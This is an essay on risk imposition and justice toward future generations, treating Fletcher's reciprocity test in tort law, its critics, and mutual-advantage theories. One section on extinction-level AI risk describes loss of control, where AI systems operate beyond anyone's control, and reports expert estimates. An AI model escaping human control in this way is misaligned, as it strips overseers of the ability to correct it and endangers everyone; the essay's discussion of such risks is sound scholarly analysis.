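# Future generations and the limits of reciprocity as a test of fair risk

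## Risk, reciprocity and people not yet born

In ethics and law, reciprocity is the idea that what one person may fairly do to another depends partly on what the other does, or could do, in return. Philosophers and legal scholars use it to explain when one person may put another in danger. It works reasonably well for two drivers on the same road, but its implications are much less clear for people who do not exist yet and can do nothing to anybody now alive.

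Suppose a laboratory is due to start a project next month. The staff expect it to succeed, which would benefit a great many people, but they put the chance that it kills everyone on Earth at one in a thousand. The risk falls on the staff, everyone else now living, and a girl who will be born next year and may be at school by the time any disaster happens. The project also affects, in some way, the people who would be living in 2500, because they will have lives if it goes well and will never exist if it kills everyone. Neither the girl nor the people of 2500 can agree or object to the project, or do anything to the laboratory while its staff are deciding.

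The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points to a real precedent. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Those in charge still set off the bomb in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but nobody knew it then.

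### Imposing a risk

Even if the laboratory's project succeeds and nobody dies, it may still have wronged people. A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Many philosophers hold that each of us has a right against some risk impositions, in addition to the right not to suffer the harm itself.

The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts with a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of someone asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns of it, so he suffers neither injury nor fright. Smith still thinks the gunman violated the sleeper's rights, and he gives three signs of this: a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the act, the state could rightly punish it afterwards, and no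 amount of amusement, for the gunman or anyone else, could have justified it.

It is harder to say which risks are wrong to impose, because nearly everything people do endangers somebody. When Smith's character makes toast, there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire and kills his neighbour. Smith presumes that the neighbour has no right that he eat untoasted bread instead. Smith also shows two problems with the view that people have rights only against risks above some threshold. First, suppose someone picks at random from a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires at the sleeper. The chance of death is one in 600,000, but the act is still morally nothing like making toast. Second, a threshold applied to each person separately favours spreading a danger around. A man who dumps a toxic chemical in a river, giving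 each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harmful exposure, might stay below a threshold that he would cross by giving a single neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance. Yet if the million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmfully exposed is about 63 percent.

The laboratory's risk differs from the river's because the deaths would all happen together. Each person's chance of dying is one in a thousand, and so is the chance that anybody dies. The laboratory does not intend any deaths. It is more like someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking who is below than someone who throws a brick at a passer-by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses this contrast to show that probabilities alone do not obviously capture the moral difference between two dangerous acts. Intention also matters, as does whether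 the people in danger have accepted the risk.

A ban on all risk imposition would not work either. If the right not to be killed included a right against every act that makes one's death slightly more likely, any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and ordinary social life would stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests starting from a presumption that each person has a right against risks imposed by others, which other considerations may override. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes exchange as one such consideration. If A may drive a car and so endanger B, then B may drive a car and endanger A. In a complicated society, the exchange has to include risks and benefits of different kinds, and it is fair to expose a person to a risk when it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

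### Two uses of reciprocity

Hansson uses reciprocity to judge whether a risk is fair. The legal scholar George Fletcher had applied a similar test to accident law in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), basing liability on nonreciprocal risk, meaning a risk greater in degree and different in order from any that the victim imposes in return. Both writers take for granted that the two parties exist and have standing to complain, and ask only how their risks compare. When one party cannot impose any risk on the other, the comparison counts against the party who creates the danger. The laboratory's staff impose a risk on the people of 2500, assuming for now that this is possible, and face none from them in return.

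Political philosophers have also used reciprocity for a different purpose, to decide who has a claim of justice in the first place. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) describes views on which people owe justice only to those with whom they have a certain relationship, much as they owe the duties of friendship only to friends. On some of these views, the relationship is cooperation. In mutual-advantage theory, principles of justice are the terms that self-interested parties accept because each gains from cooperating. These terms leave out anyone who can neither contribute nor withhold a contribution. That seems to include future people, since the living can pass things on to them but they can pass nothing back.

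The length of time between the parties matters. Gosseries and Meyer observe in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges* that mutual-advantage theories run into trouble because some generations never coexist. The girl born next year will share several decades with the younger members of the laboratory's staff, and could work for them, vote against them or look after them in old age. Excluding her for lack of reciprocity is therefore much more open to argument than excluding the people of 2500, who will never meet anyone who has met the staff.

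The fact that future people cannot reciprocate therefore leads to opposite verdicts. On one use of reciprocity it puts them outside the scope of justice, and on the other it makes the risk they bear as unfair as a risk can be. These uses don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions, and a person could accept both. But she would first have to ask whether the people of 2500 have any claim against the laboratory, and if she decided they had none, she would not go on to compare risks.

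Meijers points out that most philosophers who restrict justice to a particular group still think people owe something less demanding to everyone else, perhaps a duty not to harm them or to respect their human rights. A mutual-advantage theorist could condemn the laboratory on such grounds, but could not consistently say that it had treated the people of 2500 unjustly.

### Three groups of future people

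A disaster would affect the girl and the people of 2500 in quite different ways, and it would affect a third, easily overlooked group in yet another way.

Soon-to-be-born people are those born after someone creates a risk who are alive when the disaster would strike. The girl is one of them. Her not existing when the project begins makes little difference to whether the laboratory can harm her. Meijers gives the example of Ben, who hands defective toys to a friend planning to conceive soon. When the toys injure the child, she will be worse off than she would have been without them, and Ben will have brought that about. Likewise, if the laboratory's disaster comes when the girl is six, it takes the rest of her life from her. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have obligations to a person who does not exist at the time of the act, which Gosseries and Meyer call the non-existence challenge.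 A common reply is that the child will have rights once she exists and that people can violate those rights by what they do before then, as Ben does.

Later survivors are people born after a disaster that humanity survives in a damaged or subordinate state. Under the strict biological definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), extinction means that no living member of the species remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. Suppose the laboratory's project fails and causes such a catastrophe, and a boy is born in 2090 in one of the few places where people still farm. Or suppose most people survive the failure but permanently lose any say in how the world is run, and he grows up under arrangements no human being can change. In both cases his life is worse than most lives before the disaster, but his complaint against the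 laboratory faces a problem that the girl's does not. Without the disaster his parents would probably never have had him, so the laboratory seems to have made him no worse off than he would otherwise have been. This is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem.

Never-born people are those who will exist if humanity avoids extinction and not otherwise. If the project kills everyone, the people of 2500 belong to this group. Nothing happens to them, whereas the girl dies young and the boy grows up among ruins. Much of the dispute over extinction is about whether people who never exist can have a complaint.

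A person's birth date does not determine which group they belong to. If the project kills everyone next year, a woman who would have been alive in 2500 is never born. If it instead releases something that lies dormant until 2510 and then kills everyone, she is a soon-to-be-born person in the sense given above, even though she lives five centuries from now, and her position is close to the girl's. Philosophers usually sort future people differently. Meijers separates people who will exist from merely possible people, who exist in some futures and not in others, and he thinks that most members of later generations are merely possible. This puts later survivors and never-born people in the same group, although by and large later survivors exist only if the disaster happens and never-born people exist only if it does not.

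### Extinction-level risk from AI

An extinction-level risk is a risk that every human being dies and no one is born afterwards. Those who think AI poses such a risk mostly have in mind a loss of control, defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with people able to regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Some experts believe this could end in extinction, while others find the whole scenario implausible. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' median estimate was 10 percent and their mean was 18.3 percent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). However, the question covered lasting and severe loss of human power as well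 as extinction, and only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026 gave a median chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 of 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe there means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so their figures for extinction alone would presumably be lower. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Many of them depend on self-sustaining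 growth in general intelligence, and he argues that present systems come nowhere near this, although they can improve parts of their own machinery.

Some hold that reciprocity is the wrong test for extinction-level risk from AI, because the test compares risks that people impose on each other, and future people can neither cooperate with AI developers nor endanger them. Others hold that this one-sidedness makes extinction-level risk from AI the clearest example of an unfair risk.

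## Fletcher's test of reciprocal risk and its critics

Fletcher developed his test to explain tort law, which decides when someone who injures another person must pay for the injury. He thought legal scholars had come to treat tort law as a tool for spreading losses or reducing the cost of accidents, and had stopped asking why it is just for a particular person to pay for another's injury. He described two ways of deciding such cases, which he called paradigms.

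Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a court weighs a risk's expected harm to society against its benefits. If the benefits are greater, the risk was reasonable and the victim bears her own loss. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: a person who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the court considers only the two parties. It asks whether the defendant imposed a greater risk on the victim than she imposed on him and, separately, whether it is fair to make him pay. It does not consider how useful his activity is to everyone else.

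The two paradigms often lead to the same result. If two careful drivers collide, neither owes the other anything, whether because each endangered the other equally (reciprocity) or because ordinary driving does more good than harm (reasonableness). The results differ when a useful activity endangers outsiders. In one of Fletcher's examples, a company floats logs down a river to a mill, knowing that this may flood a farmer's crops. If the timber trade is worth more than the crops, the farmer bears the loss under the paradigm of reasonableness. Under the paradigm of reciprocity he can recover it, because he has imposed no comparable risk on the company.

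### From reservoirs to aircraft

Fletcher built the test from two old cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which reached the House of Lords in 1868, Rylands had pumped water into a new reservoir on his own land. The water broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the neighbouring coal mine, which was run by a different Fletcher. Rylands was entitled to build the reservoir and was not legally responsible for his independent contractors' carelessness, but he still had to pay. Lord Cairns explained this by calling Rylands's use of the land "non-natural". George Fletcher thinks Cairns was trying to say that Rylands had brought into a mining district a danger the miners were not used to and did not regard as part of their way of life.

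In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm. Putting out to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court agreed that he had acted reasonably. The storm drove the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage, and the ship's owner had to pay for it.

The court's reasoning in the reservoir case does not fit the moored ship case, nor the reverse. According to Fletcher, in both cases the defendant created a risk of a different order from any that the plaintiff created for him. He checks this by changing the facts. If Rylands had built in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, every owner would have risked flooding the others. If two sailors had tied their ships to one buoy in rough weather, each ship would have risked scraping the other. In those circumstances Fletcher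 would not make anyone pay without proof of carelessness. Strict liability, which requires no such proof, would only replace each owner's risk of losing his property with a risk of having to pay for somebody else's.

Fletcher illustrates the test with aircraft. People in their houses pose no danger to the planes overhead, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house should pay even if nobody flew it carelessly. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision a pilot should pay only if he flew badly. Fletcher treats animals the same way. Most households have pets, children or friends who pose some small danger to the neighbours, and these dangers offset one another, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city creates more danger than everyone else does.

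Fletcher also extends the test to ordinary negligence, since a careless driver imposes more risk on other drivers than they impose on him, and even to deliberate assault. He describes a blow as "a rapid acceleration of risk, directed at a specific victim". This is an odd way to describe a punch, but he needs it because he wants a single principle to cover all of tort law.

Fletcher's principle of equal security gives everyone a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. He modelled it on the philosopher John Rawls's first principle of justice, published in 1958, which gives each person an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all. Fletcher replaces liberty with security. People therefore have to put up with the background risks they all impose on one another, but anyone injured by a risk beyond these has a claim. Fletcher describes accepting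 background risks as a kind of waiver. A woman who drives gives up some of her security in return for the freedom to do something dangerous, so she cannot complain if a careful driver happens to hit her. Someone at home under a flight path has made no such exchange with the pilot.

### Communities of risk

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on the group considered. Fletcher uses the term "community of risk" for a group whose members impose the same order of risk on one another. Keeping a dog is reciprocal within a town, and driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally. Careless driving might be reciprocal among careless drivers, in which case one careless driver who injures another would owe her nothing.

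The result of Fletcher's test can depend on how the community is defined. A driver who hits another driver has imposed a reciprocal risk, and Fletcher says that motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal one on pedestrians. But most pedestrians also drive. In a footnote he imagines a motorist running down a man who is walking to his own parked car. The risk is nonreciprocal if the community consists of people on the road at that moment, because the walker was endangering nobody, but reciprocal if it consists of people who drive at some time during the week. Charles Fried, another legal theorist, had proposed a "risk pool" in which risks that people impose at different times cancel out. Fletcher does not say whether he accepts this.

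In the same footnote, Fletcher describes an ambulance that injures a pedestrian while speeding to help another who is already injured. The second pedestrian did not endanger the ambulance crew, but she belongs to the class of people whom ambulances rescue, and Fletcher is unsure whether the interests of that class should count. He says only that both puzzles need more thought.

Fletcher is also unsure which risks count as the same kind. He wonders whether everyone in a farming district must spray crops from the air for the risk to be reciprocal, or only half of them. Nobody does exactly what his neighbour does, so the risk cannot simply be called nonreciprocal towards everyone who doesn't take part. Fletcher accepts that the risk from one neighbour's dog offsets the risk from another's cat. He is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man who plays baseball in the street and another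 who hunts quail in the woods behind his house. He concedes that sorting such cases takes judgement and even metaphor. In his view the rival approach only looks more exact, because courts leave out the consequences they call unforeseeable before they add up the costs.

### Excuses and compensation

Fletcher recognises two excuses for imposing a nonreciprocal risk, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance, and traces both to an English case of 1616. In a case of compulsion, a New York taxi driver with a gunman on his running board jumped out of the moving cab, although there were pedestrians close by. The court did not hold him liable, and Fletcher agrees that nobody could fairly have demanded that he stay in his seat. In a case of unavoidable ignorance, a man on shore sounded his horn in dense fog to warn off a tug that was heading for land. The tug's captain was expecting a signal to guide him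 into port, so he steered towards the sound and ran aground. The man with the horn could not have been expected to know that the captain was waiting for a signal.

If a court finds an act justified, it recognises a right to act that way, and the victim has no claim. If it excuses the act, it finds only that making this defendant pay would be unfair. Because the victim has still lost her equal share of security, Fletcher suggests that she might have priority in a public insurance scheme. He expects the excuses to be rare among people who blast rock or spray crops, since they choose their work and know its dangers. The staff of the laboratory in the earlier example have put a figure on their risk, so they would find it about as hard to plead ignorance.

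Fletcher thinks a nonreciprocal risk can be permissible even when the person who imposes it has no excuse. He says that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, and that a breach of equal security does not by itself justify a ban or a criminal penalty. The person who imposes the risk must compensate anyone it injures, as a substitute for the security the victim did not get. If these payments would do the activity undesirable economic harm, he would have the state subsidise it or compensate the victims itself, rather than leave them uncompensated. His test therefore identifies who deserves compensation. It needs a further premise to show which risks are impermissible. One such premise is that a risk is permissible only if the person who imposes it can compensate those it injures.

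### Imposing a risk and being exposed to it

Suppose a man flies a small plane over a village every weekend. A woman who lives under his route sometimes lights bonfires, and the smoke could in principle confuse him. The figures below are invented, and each is an annual chance of death.

| Source of the danger | Chance that the pilot dies | Chance that the householder dies |
|---|---|---|
| His flying | 100 in a million | 1 in a million |
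| Her bonfires | 0.001 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

Fletcher's test compares the risks that two people impose on each other. The pilot imposes a risk of 1 in a million on the householder, and she imposes a risk of 1 in a billion on him. The risk he imposes is a thousand times greater, so it is nonreciprocal, and he owes her compensation if he crashes into her house. If a second pilot flies the same route as often and as carefully, and each pilot adds 5 in a million to the other's chance of dying in a collision, their risks are equal, and neither would owe the other compensation for an accident that was no one's fault.

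The first pilot might object that he is in far more danger than the householder. He is, since the risks in the columns add up to about 100 in a million for him and 1.5 in a million for her. But almost all of his danger comes from his own flying, and she neither creates that danger nor gains from it. If his exposure to his own risk made his flights reciprocal, he could make them fairer to her by flying without a parachute. That might raise his chance of death to 200 in a million, but her chance of being killed by his flying would still be 1 in a million.

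Fletcher always compares the risks people impose on one another, although the phrase "the same degree of security" could also refer to how safe each person is overall. He makes this distinction when discussing contributory negligence, the rule that a careless victim may lose her claim. If the victim's carelessness also endangered the defendant, he says, their risks become reciprocal again. In many cases she endangers only herself, and he accepts that whatever then justifies denying her claim has nothing to do with reciprocity.

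A risk-taker's own exposure can still matter as evidence. A pilot who will die if the engine fails has a strong reason to maintain it, and the householder might feel safer with him on board than with someone flying the plane from the ground. But this affects the size of the risk, and the figure of 1 in a million already includes that effect. It doesn't change who imposes the risk on whom, and the same is true of laboratory staff who would die along with everyone else.

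### Hurd's objections

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship and then argues that it is wrong in nearly every respect. She begins by asking what the person who imposes a nonreciprocal risk has gained unfairly. The shipowner in *Vincent* saved his ship at the dock owner's expense, but an airline gains nothing when its plane falls on a house. If the airline has an unfair advantage, she argues, it lies in carrying on an activity that endangers others more than they endanger the airline. Someone who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat, has that advantage from the day he brings it home until it escapes and mauls a child.

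If liability rests on nonreciprocal risk, as Fletcher holds, it shouldn't matter whether an ocelot actually mauls anyone. He ought to want every ocelot owner to pay and everyone the animal endangers to receive something. In Hurd's phrase, people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". But tort law awards damages only where there is a harm, so Fletcher's theory cannot be a good description of it. Hurd is also puzzled that Fletcher lets excuses defeat liability, since if I take your umbrella believing it to be mine, I still have to give it back.

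Fletcher could answer that courts wait for an injury because they have no other reliable way to find out who has imposed excessive risks. Hurd thinks this is a poor answer, because the police stop reckless drivers before they hit anybody. Gregory Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* that the real burden of a risk is the harm it turns into, since a risk that comes to nothing rarely stops anyone from living the life she wants. This gives Fletcher a better answer, because if Keating is right, there is good reason to make compensation depend on injury.

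If the test makes harm incidental, that is a problem for it as a theory of when courts should award damages. As a theory of when it is fair to put people in danger, however, the test has to apply before anyone knows whether harm will follow, so a defender can accept Hurd's conclusion. She does show that a consistent scheme would be hard to run. To decide whether a man's pit bull imposes a nonreciprocal risk on his neighbour, an official would need to know whether the neighbour had a tractor that could roll, a pond that could flood, a child with a boomerang or a store of poison.

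Hurd's second objection is that there are no objective risks to compare. If physical events are determined, a bullet that misses someone by an inch never had any chance of hitting him. Risk in that case is a measure of what somebody doesn't know, and its size depends on whose ignorance is being measured. Using either party's knowledge would be unfair to the other, and God would see only certainties. Hurd asks why anyone should be answerable for a risk that appears only from some fourth point of view, which neither party holds.

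Fletcher can answer Hurd more fully than she allows. The pilot and the householder can both look at accident records, so a shared body of evidence need not be an arbitrary standard. If the evidence was out of the pilot's reach, Fletcher can say that the risk was nonreciprocal and that ignorance excuses him. Hurd's objection would also count against Learned Hand's formula, which contains a probability too, and against her own example of reckless driving, which assumes that people can recognise a dangerous act when no harm has followed.

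The harder part of the objection is that the test must say when two risks are of the same kind, and anything resembles anything else under some description. Hurd imagines a man who keeps an ocelot and a neighbour who likes to hang heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots pounce from high places, so both could be said to impose "risks from above", as could people who keep pigeons or play golf. If a judge used whatever categories the statistics came in, the verdict would depend on what someone had chosen to count. Hurd quotes Fletcher's own doubts about baseball and quail, and wonders why they did not lead him to give up the theory.

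Keating's definition of reciprocity avoids much of this. He calls risks reciprocal when they are equal in probability and gravity, even if they differ in other ways. The ocelot and the safe can then be compared by the chance that each kills the neighbour. This definition drops Fletcher's idea that a nonreciprocal risk is "different in order", and it requires a scale of gravity for comparing harms as different as a flooded mine and a broken leg. The comparison is easy when both risks are of death. Any estimate of probability still depends on which past cases one counts, as Hurd says, but this uncertainty matters most when two risks are close. A thousandfold difference, like the one between the pilot and the householder, would usually remain despite considerable disagreement about the data.

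Hurd's third objection is moral. If a safe hangs over a woman as she walks to work but never falls, and she never hears about it, her life has gone no worse than if it had not been there. Hurd concludes that security from unknown risks that come to nothing is not a good, so Fletcher has nothing to distribute equally. She allows that whoever hung the safe may be culpable, but says he has not wronged the woman, because he did her no harm. Smith's gunman, who fires an empty chamber at a sleeping man, is a difficult case for her. Most people would say he wronged the sleeper, but Hurd can say only that he is blameworthy and perhaps punishable. The difference is small for someone deciding whether to fire, since on either view he has a decisive reason not to.

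Hurd still thinks the theory explains some things better than its rivals do. Courts hold insane people liable for the injuries they cause, which is hard to justify by desert or deterrence but makes sense if insane people impose risks that others do not return. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a patient with less than an even chance of surviving five years lost some of that chance because doctors were slow to diagnose his lung cancer. Nobody could show that the delay had probably killed him, but the court allowed the claim. Hurd says the best explanation is that the court was making the defendant pay for the risk of death. She thinks this counts against the decision, not in favour of Fletcher.

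### Avoidability and benefit

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (2014), the legal philosopher Adam Slavny accepts that one can compare risks but denies that the comparison settles who should pay. He considers fairness, standing and causation as moral rationales for nonreciprocity and finds none compelling. He then argues from cases that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed.

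Two invented examples show why it matters whether the victim could have avoided the harm and who benefits from the risk. A farmer sprays his fields from the air once a year and tells his neighbours the date well in advance. One neighbour keeps bees and could protect them by closing the hives for an hour, but doesn't bother. The farmer's risk is nonreciprocal, but the beekeeper could easily have avoided the loss. In the other example, volunteers fly an air ambulance over a village, free of charge and solely for the villagers' benefit. They too impose a nonreciprocal risk, but it seems harsh to treat them like a weekend pilot.

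Slavny has since developed the two considerations into a positive view in his book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023). *Making Up for What?*, Fornaroli's review of the book, describes two principles. The Benefit Principle divides the cost of an injury in proportion to how much each party gains from the risky activity, and the Avoidance Principle places the cost on the party who could have avoided the risk more cheaply. Neither involves comparing risks. Fornaroli finds it plausible that fairness can create duties to compensate, but wonders why Slavny does not add a third principle under which whoever can best afford to pay does so. Fletcher would have rejected that principle, since he held that liability should depend on what a person has done and not on who he is.

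A defender of Fletcher can say that his theory already partly accounts for avoidability. The excuse of compulsion covers defendants who could not reasonably have acted otherwise, and the rule on contributory negligence covers victims who carelessly endangered the defendant. But the beekeeper endangered only his own bees, and Fletcher admits that reciprocity does not explain cases like that, so Slavny has found a gap. The defender can also say that Fletcher excludes only benefits to society at large, because otherwise a court could always tell the farmer that the timber trade was worth more than his crops. Fletcher has no comparable reason to ignore a benefit to the victim herself.

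Slavny's two considerations count against the same person as Fletcher's test when only one party could have avoided the risk and that party also gets all or most of the benefit. They matter most when the victim shared in the benefit or could easily have avoided the risk.

### Keating's repaired version

Keating keeps reciprocity but derives it from the more general idea that people who benefit from a risky activity should bear its burdens, as nearly as possible in proportion to what they gain. He reaches this idea by asking on what terms free and equal people would agree to expose one another to accidents. Each wants both the liberty to do things that endanger others and security from what others do. When risks are reciprocal and worth running, everyone gives up the same amount of security for the same amount of liberty, and the liberty gained is worth more to each person than the security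 lost.

Keating holds that some nonreciprocal risks are fair too. Tanker trucks full of petrol can explode, and very few people ever want to drive one, so the right to do so is worth little to most people. They still gain from cheap deliveries. Keating considers such a risk reasonable if its potential victims, as a class and before anyone knows who will be hurt, are better off permitting it than forbidding it. It is still not fully fair, because many people share the benefit and a few are burned. Strict liability corrects this as far as money can. Without it, Keating says, the victims would have to live with knowing that the community is prepared to use up their lives and limbs whenever it benefits from doing so.

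Keating also thinks that Fletcher stopped too early when he declared reciprocal risks fair. Householders who put up with the smell when a neighbour empties a cesspool will soon make a similar smell themselves, so the harm evens out along with the risk. Serious car accidents are too rare for their harm to even out. Two drivers may impose identical risks on each other for forty years, and one may end up in a wheelchair while the other is never hurt. Keating's remedy is insurance that spreads the cost over everyone who creates the same kind of risk. Without insurance, strict liability would only move a ruinous loss from one unlucky person to another, and in that case he thinks Fletcher's test is the best available.

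Insurance brings his scheme halfway to the one Hurd thought Fletcher should want. Everyone who creates the risk pays a premium, much like a tax on the risk, whether or not they hurt anyone. But only the injured receive anything, and Hurd would say this fails to redress the wrong of exposing the others.

Fletcher had rejected spreading losses in this way because he considered it a kind of redistribution that belongs with taxation. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, agrees that liability must depend on what people have done. He argues that businesses meet this condition because they have chosen to profit from an activity that brings certain accidents with it. His later article uses the example of the US Coast Guard, which gives its sailors shore leave for its own benefit as well as theirs. When a drunken sailor returning to his ship caused a drydock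 to flood, it was fair for the Coast Guard to pay, since drunkenness is a predictable result of shore leave.

Keating therefore permits nonreciprocal risks only if potential victims stand to gain in advance and those whom the activity injures are compensated afterwards. Compensation is least adequate for the worst harms. Keating acknowledges that the harm in a wrongful death suit is beyond repair, and that the family wants someone to accept responsibility. According to Fornaroli, Slavny distinguishes negating a harm, so that the victim's life goes just as it would have gone, from counterbalancing it with some other good, and thinks harms that can be negated are easier to justify. A payment can negate the loss of a dock or a crop but not a death, and after a disaster that killed everyone there would be nobody to pay or receive it.

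## Why mutual-advantage theories leave out future people

Fletcher's test assumes that the person in danger has standing to complain. Mutual-advantage theorists first ask whether she does. Their reasoning has three premises and seems to rule out everyone who will live centuries from now.

1. Principles of justice are the terms on which self-interested people agree to cooperate, so they bind a person only towards those whose cooperation benefits her.
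2. Someone's cooperation benefits her only if he can help to produce a surplus, meaning more than she would have without him, or can make her worse off by refusing to cooperate.
3. People not yet born can neither add to what the living have nor withhold anything from them, and they cannot threaten them.

It follows that the living owe future people nothing as a matter of justice. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

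### Hume, Gauthier and Rawls

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice are useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, mentions two, limited altruism and a relative scarcity of goods. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, or if there were plenty of everything, nobody would need rules about who owns what. In a desperate famine, the rules would do no good, and people would stop following them. Hume also thought that justice requires some equality of power. He imagined rational creatures living among human beings, so weak that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would owe such creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not as a matter of justice.

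The people of 2500 meet two of these conditions. The living care about them only a little, and the two groups compete for scarce goods, since nobody in 2500 can burn oil that someone burns today. But however strong or clever they may be, they have no power over the living, because they cannot affect the past. Contract theories typically place obligations to the future outside justice, so keeping such an obligation looks much like giving a present. Hiskes (2009), in *Reflexive Reciprocity and Intergenerational Environmental Justice*, attributes this exclusion to future people's failure to meet Hume's conditions.

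A generation that inherits no usable energy or raw materials may be too poor for rules of justice to help it, and whether the people of 2500 end up that poor depends partly on how much earlier generations save. Suppose the right principles are those that every generation living in the circumstances of justice would agree to. A generation could then lose its say because its predecessors took too much. Hubin points out that nobody can tell which generations have a say without knowing how much the principles require people to save, or settle the principles without knowing which generations have a say.

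David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives the idea of mutual advantage a more exact form. Suppose two farmers can each harvest 3 tonnes of grain alone, or 8 tonnes in total if they work together. The extra 2 tonnes are the cooperative surplus. Each farmer begins by claiming as much of it as she could take without leaving the other worse off than if he worked alone, which is all 2 tonnes. Gauthier thinks rational bargainers would then choose the division that makes the largest concession, measured as a fraction of the claim, as small as possible. Here each concedes half her claim and gets 4 tonnes in total. Nobody can claim part of a surplus she did nothing to produce. A woman born in 2400 adds nothing to the harvest, so she has no claim to any of the surplus.

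Gauthier also holds that, before people bargain, nobody may improve her own position by worsening someone else's. Future people seem to need this protection. But Gauthier thinks a self-interested person has reason to accept the restriction only because she expects to cooperate with the people it protects, so it does not apply where cooperation is impossible.

John Rawls described a society as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage", but he wanted the terms of cooperation to be fair and did not think self-interested bargaining guaranteed this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote: "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us." He was answering the complaint that later generations unfairly profit from the labour of earlier ones, not arguing that justice excludes future people. He replied that nobody can change the order in which generations live, so the order itself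 is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. He also argued that each generation should save for its successors.

Rawls had some trouble deriving duties to future people from his own starting point. He asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or how rich their society was, but did know that they were all alive at the same time. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, point out that nothing prevents these people from deciding that no one has any duty to posterity. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and the choice cannot affect what they did. Rawls dealt with this by assuming that each person choosing cares about someone in the next generation. Partridge (1977), in *Rawls and Posterity*, traces the difficulty to Rawls's definition of society. If justice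 consists of fair terms among people who interact, justice between generations looks almost like a contradiction.

### Generations that never meet

The exclusion argument concerns what one generation owes to later ones. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which is about climate change, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) considers what happens when every generation in a long sequence looks after itself. He calls the simplest version, in which no two generations overlap, the pure intergenerational problem.

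He compares it with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two factories share a lake. Both owners would rather have neither factory pollute than have both pollute, but each does better by polluting, whatever the other does. If each acts in his own interest, both factories pollute and both owners end up worse off than if neither factory had.

Suppose four generations, A, B, C and D, live one after another. Each begins with 10 units of well-being, gains 3 if it overpollutes, and loses 5 if the generation just before it did. These figures are invented.

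| Generation | Every generation holds back | Every generation overpollutes | Only A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Each generation gains 3 by overpolluting, whatever the previous generation did. B gets 13 instead of 10 if A held back, and 8 instead of 5 if A did not. Yet B, C and D would all be better off if every generation held back than if every generation overpolluted. The damage grows with the number of generations. With twenty generations, the total falls from 200 to 165 if all of them overpollute.

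The factory owners can solve their problem in several ways. For example, both gain from a clean lake, so both have reason to sign an agreement that fines whoever breaks it. Generation A has no such reason, because it gets 13 if everyone overpollutes and 10 if no one does. Its refusal affects everyone after it, since by Gardiner's account later generations have no reason to comply if earlier ones did not. Even if A chose not to overpollute out of kindness, it would not help much, because B would take the benefit and overpollute, leaving C no better off than before (last column).

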